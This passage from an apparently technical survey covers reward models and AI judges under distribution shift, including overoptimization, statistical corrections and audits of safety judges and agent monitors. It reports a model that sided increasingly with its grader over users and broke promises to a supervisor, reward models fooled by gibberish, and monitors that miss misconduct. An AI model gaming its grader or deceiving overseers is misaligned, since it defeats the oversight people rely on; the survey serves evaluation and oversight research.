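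They applied this test to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and European law at later stages. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the evidence on the other two was mixed.

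Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when they said it rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

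The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. These results come from models without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early model break far fewer promises, probably because they discussed honesty so much.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of another model to please the grader, users or the company's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. It sometimes failed for the version trained to please users, which still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

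Gao and colleagues measured smooth overoptimization curves, but warned that these leave out deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because their language models were too weak to attempt it. If later models respond to what they have learned about their graders, overoptimization may not follow the same curves.

### Accuracy as a predictor of training results

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, but rare errors barely affect that accuracy. Of the two invented evaluators above, the one with normal noise orders 75% of random pairs correctly, and the one with the rare ten-point error orders 99.9% correctly. The less accurate evaluator still selects better responses when choosing among 1,000 or more samples.

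Accuracy also ignores the size of score differences, which matters for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training a language model with even a perfectly accurate reward model can be extremely slow if the reward model gives the language model's responses nearly equal scores. A less accurate reward model whose scores differ more across responses can produce a better language model in the same training time.

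The experimental evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found weak support for the idea that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Their reward models ranged from near chance to fairly good, and across such a range almost any measure of quality should help predict how well a model withstands optimization. Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation for RewardBench 2, but it was for best-of-n sampling, not training.

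Rafailov and colleagues tested whether models trained with DPO and two other methods wrote better summaries when they were more accurate as implicit reward models. Accuracy had little or no correlation with summary quality for DPO and one of the other methods. The third method showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models were better at both. In all three methods, the same network scores and writes responses, so the result may not carry over to a separate reward model.

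High accuracy does not protect a reward model against strong optimization. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2 gave random gibberish low scores but scored optimized gibberish above sensible reference answers.

These results support using accuracy to reject poor reward models, but not to choose among good ones. Accuracy on the original responses is more informative for best-of-n sampling with a small n than for long reinforcement learning runs, because such sampling stays close to those responses. For a long run, the more direct test is to optimize against each candidate reward model and have people judge the results.

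### Limiting divergence

The standard safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the model's divergence from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty only had the effect of stopping training early. At any given divergence, a language model trained with the penalty got a higher score from the small reward model than one trained without it, but no higher gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

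A limit on divergence restricts how far the responses move but not in which direction. A small, well-aimed change can exploit a reward model while adding little divergence, whereas a large change in harmless details of style can reach the limit without affecting quality. The form of the limit can matter too. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses. IPO kept divergence lower and was less prone to overoptimization, and with the largest model it showed almost none. Adding a length penalty to DPO did not prevent overoptimization, which suggests that length was not the only feature the models exploited.

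Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests setting the limit near ln(pM), which grows slowly as developers collect more comparisons. Here p stands for how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, which is unknown in practice. A developer can more easily find the peak by having people judge samples from several stages of training.

### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can also make the score harder to exploit instead of limiting optimization. One way is to use an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. In the earlier example, where quality and noise have equal variances, half of any increase in a single reward model's score reflects higher quality. Averaging four reward models with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises that share to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80%. If half of the noise variance is common to all four models, the share is only 62%,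 and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

A pessimistic score goes further by taking the lowest score in the ensemble, or by subtracting a penalty when the members disagree. This would remove the rare ten-point error if only one member made it. If every member made it, they would agree, so the penalty would have no effect and disagreement would also fail as a warning sign.

Whether ensembles work depends on how much their members' errors differ. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues; according to its title, reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They also cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that training on pessimistic scores can succeed where training on the plain scores fails, if the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough.

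Results in translation are similarly mixed. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) chose translations using several metrics at once. This took more computation but produced translations that matched human judgment better than those chosen with a single metric. Schmidt and colleagues, however, gained almost nothing by averaging four metrics, probably because the metrics shared errors.

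### Collecting labels during training

Errors that all the reward models share call for new human judgments. Developers can stop partway through reinforcement learning, have people compare the language model's latest responses, train a new reward model on those comparisons and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds then raises the final quality by

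βd ln k

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at a quality of 1.36. Covering the same distance in two rounds would add 0.94. The estimate can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because it would then imply unlimited gains. It also assumes that each new reward model is as good on the latest responses as the first one was on the original ones, which becomes less likely if people also struggle to notice the remaining errors.

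## Detecting the gap and correcting for it

Only new human judgments can show how often an evaluator agrees with people on new material, but developers usually start with cheaper checks that need none. These checks can show that the data have changed or that an evaluator is unstable, but not that its verdicts are right.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove a version of this limit for AI judges that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Suppose people at one company accept every answer and people at another accept a random half, while the answers and the judge's scores are the same at both. A method that uses only the answers and scores can't distinguish the companies, so it must give both the same probability. A probability of 75% is off by 25 points at each company, and any other value is further off at one of them.

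### Checks that need no new labels

One check looks for inputs unlike the source data. A classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, as described earlier, can do this and also supply importance weights. The weights show how much of an old test still applies. Source items with weights wᵢ carry about as much information about the target as

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

equally weighted items. In the earlier example, 80 easy pairs had a weight of 0.25 and 20 hard pairs had a weight of 4. This gives 100²/325, so the 100 source pairs are worth only about 31.

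Such a classifier can be very simple. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) used one whose only inputs were text lengths and summary statistics of a factuality score. The classifier helped adapt a filter for false medical claims to harder questions. Afrin and Shihab had less success across tasks as different as mathematics and summarization. Weighting worked on shifts they constructed, but not when they estimated the weights from the words in real questions.

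A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs also flags harmless differences, such as a new document template. It will miss a change in the criterion for judging inputs, because the inputs stay the same.

Disagreement among evaluators is more closely related to error. If two evaluators give opposite verdicts on 30% of target pairs, one of them must be wrong on each of those pairs, so their error rates average at least 15%. Low disagreement doesn't guarantee low error, because both could be wrong on every pair.

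Disagreement between evaluators therefore reveals more when they make different mistakes. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference* found that several language models caught quite different false claims in medical answers, so a group of them is more useful than any one. In a less favorable example, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to look for wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that vision models tend to misidentify. One annotator also labeled images without seeing the judges' verdicts. Measured against that person's labels, the labels that both judges flagged included about two thirds of the wrong ones in some parts of the collection, but almost none in the part taken from ImageNet-A, so the judges' agreement that a label was correct meant little there.

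### Rewrites that should not change the verdict

Developers can also test an evaluator by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the formatting, and checking whether the verdict flips. If the change didn't affect the right answer, a flip means the evaluator is wrong on one of the two versions. A flip rate of 20% therefore implies an average error rate of at least 10% across the versions.

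Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, developed a statistical test based on this idea. It starts with pairs that people have already labeled and measures the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, using the Bradley-Terry formula. For each pair, let Δ be the confidence before the rewrite minus the confidence after it. Over N pairs, the test computes

effect size = mean(Δ) / standard deviation(Δ)

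t = √N × effect size

If the rewrite has no systematic effect, a rise in confidence should be as likely as a fall of the same size. The test therefore flips the signs of the Δs at random many times and counts how often t is at least as large as in the real data. If confidence fell on all of ten pairs, for example, only one of the 1,024 possible sign patterns would give a t that large, so the p-value would be about 0.001. A reward model fails if the drop is statistically significant and its effect size exceeds a tolerance the user sets. Testing many rewrites makes false alarms more likely, so Zang and colleagues add a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures.

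They tried ten rewrites on 26 reward models, using chat questions from the benchmark RM-Bench. Confidence fell significantly for the following numbers of models:

| Rewrite | Applied to | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | Responses | 22 |
| Synonyms for key words | Responses | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 |
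| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Translation plus structured formatting | Responses | 11 |
| Structured formatting | Responses | 9 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Responses | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that changes to the responses are the greater risk, but the rewrites that caused the most failures, translation and synonyms, are also the most likely to alter the quality of a response. The paper describes them in one place as changing the "semantic core". If a clumsy synonym spoils the better response, a reward model should become less confident. The effect of web links and usernames is harder to explain this way, since a random link after the question can't change which response is better, and half of the models still lost confidence.

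A reward model can also lose confidence without making an error. If its confidence in the right response falls from 95% to 90%, it still picks that response. And a model that always prefers flattery can pass all of these tests, because it makes the same mistake before and after each rewrite.

To see whether the test predicts training results, Zang and colleagues took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and used each to train two copies of a language model, one on ordinary data and one on data with the same kinds of rewrites. GPT-5 then compared the copies. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse the copy trained on rewritten data tended to do against the other (Spearman correlation −0.881).

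That figure partly reflects the choice of reward models from the two extremes. If every low-risk model did better than every high-risk one, but the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The experiment shows that the test can identify reward models that handle these rewrites poorly during training, but not that it predicts overall agreement with people.

One more check reuses old labels to detect changes in the evaluator. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed audit set of items with known labels and rerunning the evaluator on it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or output settings change. For long projects, it also suggests scheduled checks, such as quarterly ones. A stable score on the audit set means that the evaluator hasn't changed much on those items, but it doesn't show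 whether the target data have moved away from them.

### Drawing a sample from the target

The direct way to measure how well an evaluator agrees with people on the target data is to have people label a random sample of target outputs. If the evaluator's scores determine which outputs users see, as in best-of-n sampling, the sample should come from the selected outputs. The labelers should be the people whose judgment matters, or at least follow the same instructions, because otherwise the labels won't reveal a change in how those people judge the outputs.

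If the evaluator agrees with people on a share a of n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n )

| Agreement | Margin with 200 labels | Margin with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±6.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 80% | ±5.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| 95% | ±3.0 points | ±1.4 points |

Two hundred labels are enough to detect a fall in agreement from 90% to 75%, but not to distinguish 80% from 77%. Detecting rare failures takes more labels, because even if people find no serious errors in 200 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

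These margins are too narrow if the items aren't independent. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues resampled whole images instead of individual ratings in their audit of captioning metrics. Suppose a developer labels four responses to each of 50 prompts, and the evaluator's errors on responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 labels then provide as much information as about 200/(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 105 independent ones.

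Dividing the target data into strata, using criteria such as generator, subject or expected difficulty, makes better use of the same number of labels. The evaluator from the earlier example is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones. If 20% of the target pairs are hard, a simple random sample of 200 pairs gives an overall margin of error of ±4.5 points, but it contains only about 40 hard pairs, for which the margin is ±15 points. Labeling 100 pairs of each kind and weighting the results by 80% and 20% reduces the margins to ±3.9 points overall and ±9.6 points on the hard pairs.

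The checks from the previous sections can help define the groups. A developer might label more of the outputs on which evaluators disagree or that a detector marks as unfamiliar. But the developer also has to label some of the outputs that appear safe, since errors the evaluators share would be among them.

Having two people label some of the items lets the developer report inter-annotator agreement next to the evaluator's, as Schmidt and colleagues recommend.

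Samples also go out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets with dated items. Recent results consistently predicted a model's near-future performance better than older results, which were more likely to be far off. The study measured models' own performance rather than their reliability as judges, but a judge's inputs also change over time.

### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

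Often the developer wants an average rather than a verdict on each output, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that people would accept. *Prediction-Powered Inference*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), describes a way to estimate it from a large number of machine predictions and a small number of trusted labels. With an AI judge as the source of the predictions, the estimate is

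mean judge score on all outputs + mean of (human label − judge score) on the labeled outputs

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and people label a random 200 of them. The judge passes 80% of this sample but people accept only 70%, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 80 − 10 = 70%. If the developer had measured the correction on source data, where the judge's pass rate was only two points too high, the estimate would have been 78%. Collecting more source labels would make that estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

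The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( Var(judge − human) / n + Var(judge) / N )

for n labeled outputs and N judged ones. With N in the thousands, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term, which depends on how often the judge and people differ. In the example, the 200 human labels alone would give a margin of ±6.4 points. If the judge differs from people on 20% of outputs, passing 15% that they would reject and failing 5% that they would accept, its 10,000 verdicts reduce the margin only to ±6.1. If it differs on 12% (11% and 1%), the margin is ±4.7.

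A bad enough judge would make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

mean human label + λ × ( mean judge score on all outputs − mean judge score on the labeled ones )

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and λ = 0 leaves the judge out. For the judge that differs on 20% of outputs, the best value here is about 0.55, which reduces the margin to ±5.6.

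Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the original method on scientific and census data. It needed 189 human-labeled images to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, while the usual method needed 449. Across six problems, it reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 60%. One of the problems involved a covariate shift with known weights, but the basic method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled items come from the same distribution.

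### How many labels a judge can save

A judge saves fewer human labels when the model being tested is as good as the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that the judge can then at most halve the number of labels a developer needs, however many outputs the judge scores.

The result applies under certain conditions. Both the human labels and the judge's verdicts are yes or no, people label a random sample, and the method of correction is unbiased. The judge's agreement with people must be at least 50% but no higher than the share of the model's outputs that people accept. The best possible gain is then

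value of each label = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half.

Suppose people accept 90% of a model's outputs, and three judges each agree with them on 90%:

| Judge's errors | Share the judge passes | What 1,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects some good outputs but catches every bad one | 80% | 1,800 |
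| Makes both kinds of error equally often | 90% | about 1,250 |
| Passes everything | 100% | 1,000 |

Even the best of these judges makes as many mistakes as the model does, so it raises one false alarm for every real failure, and the gain can't exceed a factor of two. The judge with equal errors happens to get the average exactly right, but it saves fewer labels than the judge whose average is ten points too low, because a developer can correct a known bias, while random errors make the verdicts less informative.

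The same paper shows that a high agreement rate guarantees little when developers use a judge's verdicts without correction. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 20 points.

Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings in practice than the bound allows. On the question-answering benchmark MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, yes-or-no verdicts from the leading models of the time gave savings of less than a factor of two, except when those models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings, but they stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models.

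The gain can exceed the limit when the judge is better. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum gain is a factor of four. Judges are most likely to be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when developers have enough data to train a specialized evaluator. Labeling by strata may also help, though in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely raised the gain above a factor of two for the strongest models.

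Using fewer labels doesn't always save money. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of a trusted label at about 16 times that of a judge's score. At that ratio, 500 labels and 10,000 scores cost as much as 1,125 labels, so using them in place of 1,000 labels would cost more. Labels from medical or legal experts are far more expensive, which makes the same replacement worthwhile.

### Correcting for known error rates

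Sometimes a developer has labeled data from an earlier project but none from the target. An older method can still work, if the evaluator's error rates stay the same. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For an evaluator that flags bad outputs, sensitivity is the share of bad outputs it flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs it leaves alone. The flagged share is then

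flagged = sensitivity × bad + (1 − specificity) × (1 − bad)

and solving for the true share of bad outputs gives

bad = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If an evaluator flags 26% of outputs, the developer can't tell from that figure alone what share should have been flagged. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true share is (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8 = 20%. If specificity on the target data is really 0.8, the true share is 0.06/0.7, or about 9%. If specificity is 0.74, every flag could be a false alarm.

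*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction to AI judges. The correction's main advantage over prediction-powered inference is that it allows the share of correct answers to differ between the labeled data and the target. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. In the labeled data, 25% of answers are correct, but the judge passes 45%, which is 20 points too many. In the target, 50% are correct and the judge passes 60%. Subtracting 20 points from 60% gives 40%, which is wrong, while the error-rate formula gives the correct share, (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

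*Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this advantage by comparing the error-rate correction with its own method, which converts judge scores into expected human ratings. When the share of good outputs changed, the correction had an average bias below 0.7 points, while the paper's own method was off by as much as 14 points.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the error rates are themselves estimates. A specificity of 0.9 measured on 200 good outputs has a margin of error of about ±4 points. In the earlier example, that alone would put the true share of bad outputs anywhere between 16% and 24%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, along with a rule for dividing the labels between correct and incorrect answers. If the judge above passed 40% of the target answers, the rule would assign about 2.6 times as many labels to incorrect answers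 as to correct ones.

When new target labels are available, using them directly may be better than using them to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same number of labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected judge to be more precise, even in the most favorable case, where half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena had a combination of sensitivity and specificity that made the corrected judge more precise, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

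The same correction can set a pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the highest acceptable failure rate, α, into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags:

limit = false alarm rate + (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × α

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a false alarm rate of 0.1 and an α of 5%, the limit is 14%. If the false alarm rate on the target is only 0.05, a model that stays just under the limit could have a failure rate of 10.6%, about twice what the developer meant to allow.

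### When error rates don't carry over

The error-rate correction depends on an assumption that often fails. *Variation in Verification*, for instance, found that judges miss a larger share of wrong answers when a stronger model writes them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much damage this can do to a comparison between two models. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead, in percentage points, were:

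| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were worse at evaluating Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models made the estimates worse than no correction. The 95% intervals also excluded zero, so a developer would have confidently concluded that the weaker model was better. Using separate error rates for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimates favored the better model but overstated its lead.

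The denominator of the correction explains why the errors were so large. It is known as Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth and 1 for a perfect judge. The correction divides by J, so a J of 0.2 multiplies any mismatch by five. The two judges had a J of only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

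Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference, with confidence intervals, before reusing error rates. This requires labels for every model's outputs, which removes some of the saving. The check also misses some failures. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in J were not statistically significant. Using shared error rates still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero.

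*Hard or Mislabeled?* ran into the same problem when estimating what share of images were mislabeled. When corrected with the judges' error rates from four other sets of images, the estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on the set. It was 48% when corrected with error rates measured against human labels. A developer with only one of the four sets would have seen a single figure, with no sign of how uncertain it was.

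One response is to give a range instead of a single estimate. If specificity is somewhere between 0.8 and 0.9 in the example with 26% flagged, the share of bad outputs is between 9% and 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. That helps if the developer knows which kinds matter, but the developer still has to obtain the rates.

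### Correcting individual scores

Correcting an average does not change the individual verdicts. A company that sends every answer with a score below 0.8 to a human reviewer needs each score to be reliable. It can recalibrate the scores with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant T. With T = 2, a judge's score of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

Afrin and Shihab tested how well such adjustments carry over between eight tasks, using 13 judges and 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model, source task and target task. The difference in how often answers are correct on the source and target tasks was a weak warning sign of calibration problems. The correlation was 0.25 with one answering model and 0.09 with another, and the interval for the 0.25 figure included zero.

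Suppose, for example, that a judge gives half of the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On one task, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. On another, the two percentages are reversed, and every score is off by 50 percentage points. Half of all answers are correct on both tasks, so we can't tell the tasks apart by the overall rate.

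A few labels from the target data were more useful. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 of them did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted to source data. Platt scaling fits two constants instead of one, so the source of the labels may only partly explain the difference. Automatic rules, not people, decided which answers were correct, and each test had only 24 items.

Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can repair a threshold but can't correct an evaluator that scores the wrong response higher. Fixing that takes further training on labels from the target data. Zouhar and colleagues, for example, improved COMET's agreement with annotators by adding 1,000 biomedical ratings. A developer who retrains this way needs to set aside a random sample to measure the result, because the evaluator may have memorized the labels it trained on.

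## Reward models and AI judges used in oversight

Learned evaluators do much of the work of AI oversight, which means checking that an AI system behaves as people want and stepping in when it doesn't. They reward behavior during training, grade safety tests before release and flag suspicious outputs after it. The data are often unfamiliar in all of these roles, because the model in training keeps changing, safety testers deliberately try unusual inputs, and users make requests that no test included. Correcting an evaluator takes people who can recognize a good output, and they may be hard to find in AI oversight.

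### What a wrong verdict costs

A reward model's consistent mistakes are the most harmful ones in training. If it tends to give high scores to confident false claims, training makes those claims more common and can lead to overoptimization. Similarly, a model learns not to admit that it couldn't finish a task if the reward model tends to penalize it for doing so.

In a safety test, the failure rate is the share of answers that the judge flags as harmful, and a company may use it to decide whether to release a model. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 2% of the test requests, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless answers. The reported failure rate is 6.7%. A second model gives harmful answers to 4% of the requests, but it writes in a style that the judge is less likely to flag, so the judge catches 60% of the harmful answers and flags only 1% of the harmless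 ones. Its reported rate is 3.4%, about half the first model's, even though it gives harmful answers twice as often.

When an evaluator monitors a system in use, its mistakes either waste reviewers' time or leave harmful behavior undetected. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one such monitor. After a coding agent finishes a session, a judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agent's actions and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Suppose a similar monitor reads 100,000 sessions, 100 of which contain misconduct, and it catches 95% of the misconduct and flags 1% of the other sessions. Reviewers get 95 real cases and 999 false alarms. If a new agent's behavior raises the false alarm rate to 3%, reviewers have to read about 3,100 sessions to find the same 95 cases.

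The five missed cases are harder to measure because reviewers see only what the monitor flags. They learn how many flags are wrong but not how much misconduct gets through. To find out, they would have to sample the unflagged sessions and read about 20,000 to expect to find one missed case.

Tests can give good results before release and still miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

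### Changes in style and in the definition of harm

A safety judge can miss more harm when nothing changes except how the answer is written. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers to harmful requests, half of which people had labeled harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in three ordinary styles. A person who labeled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels on 99% to 100% of them. This is therefore close to a pure covariate shift. Four open safety judges scored both versions. The results for the style with the largest effect were:

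| Judge | Harms missed, original | Harms missed, rewritten | False alarms, original | False alarms, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

With one of the new styles, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers instead of 6. With so few answers, the 24-point rise in the miss rate has a margin of error of about 16 points, but even an 8-point rise would matter in a safety test. The classifier's overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75% because it also raised fewer false alarms, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed most of the change. Another style slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

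*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces a software library for testing judges, also found that small changes in formatting and wording affected verdicts. No judge setup was reliable on every test.

Judges can also fail when the criterion changes. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and on what the organization running the test counts as harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, put this information in the prompts of 13 judges, some general-purpose and some built for safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe. A judge given a new policy in its prompt may therefore not apply it.

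### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers used five testing methods to try to make four open models comply with 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful, and four safety judges assessed the same answers. On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, three of the judges were right only 51% to 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

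The judges' performance depended on the combination of model and testing method. With the same method, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. For JailJudge, another judge, the AUC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the methods. AUC doesn't depend on the pass mark, so moving the pass mark would not have solved the problem.

The judges also made the same mistakes. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Three of the four judges were each right on 51% to 59% of answers overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors were independent, each judge's accuracy would have been the same in both cases. Taking a majority vote or averaging the scores therefore helps little.

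Some of these shared errors may come from the labels. The annotators rated whether a model was trying to comply, so an answer could count as harmful even if it came with caveats or its instructions wouldn't work. Judges that define harm more narrowly would all disagree with such labels. Mistaken labels would also produce shared errors, but they can't explain results this low. The researchers checked 90 labeling assignments and agreed with 95% of them. If one label in twenty were wrong at random, a perfect judge would still score about 90% on the balanced subset.

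A more serious limitation is how the researchers chose which answers to label. Most attempts to make a model misbehave end in a refusal, and labeling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. They therefore labeled only answers that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Human labelers judged 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were right.

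This selection removes the easy cases. Suppose a safety test produces 10,000 answers, of which 9,000 are plain refusals and 1,000 are ambiguous, and half of the ambiguous ones are harmful. One judge flags all the ambiguous answers and none of the refusals. A second judge gives every refusal a lower score than any ambiguous answer, but can barely tell which ambiguous answers are harmful, with an AUC of 0.55. Over all 10,000 answers, its AUC is

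(9,000 × 1 + 500 × 0.55) / 9,500 = 0.98

because 9,000 of the 9,500 harmless answers are refusals. An audit of the flagged answers would report 0.55.

The near-chance figures therefore measure how well a second judge can check the first judge's flags, not how well safety judges perform on all outputs. This is still useful because a developer might hope to use a second judge to filter out false alarms. The audit can't show how many harmful answers the first judge passed, because nobody labeled the answers it passed.

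Even so, such a high share of false flags can distort published comparisons. Safety tests often count a request as a failure if the judge flags any of a model's answers to it. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a completely safe model given 100 independent attempts at each request would fail on 63% of requests. The researchers corrected the reported success rates by multiplying each by the share of flags that people had confirmed. After this correction, the testing method that had looked most effective on one model ranked as the least effective.

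One recommendation is to collect several flagged answers before counting a request as a failure. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged answer is harmful rises from 22% with one flag to 71% with five. Errors on the same request are probably not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

The researchers also built a benchmark from the 41 requests that the judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. They chose the requests by accuracy on the same data, so accuracy would probably be lower on new answers. A test limited to easily judged requests could also leave out subtler kinds of harm.

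### A judge checked on unflagged answers

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examined whether an AI agent becomes less safe when it can draw on memories of earlier tasks. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. As a human check, one person labeled 855 pairs of answers, including answers that had not been flagged. Each pair had one answer written without memory and one with it.

| | Without memory | With memory |
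|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 83 | 177 |
| Flagged by the judge | 114 | 287 |
| Unsafe answers the judge missed | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms | 35 | 112 |

The judge did far better than chance and caught nearly every unsafe answer. But it flagged 16.5% of the safe answers written with memory, compared with 4.5% of those written without it. Memory raised the share of unsafe answers by 11 percentage points in the person's ratings and by 20 points in the judge's ratings.

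Using several judges doesn't remove the need to check their accuracy. *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026), a paper on making open models safer, graded its tests by the majority vote of three judges. On about 280,000 answers, all three gave the same verdict only about 22% of the time, whereas three random yes-or-no verdicts would agree 25% of the time. At least one judge must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates average at least 26%.

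### Training a strong evaluator on weak labels

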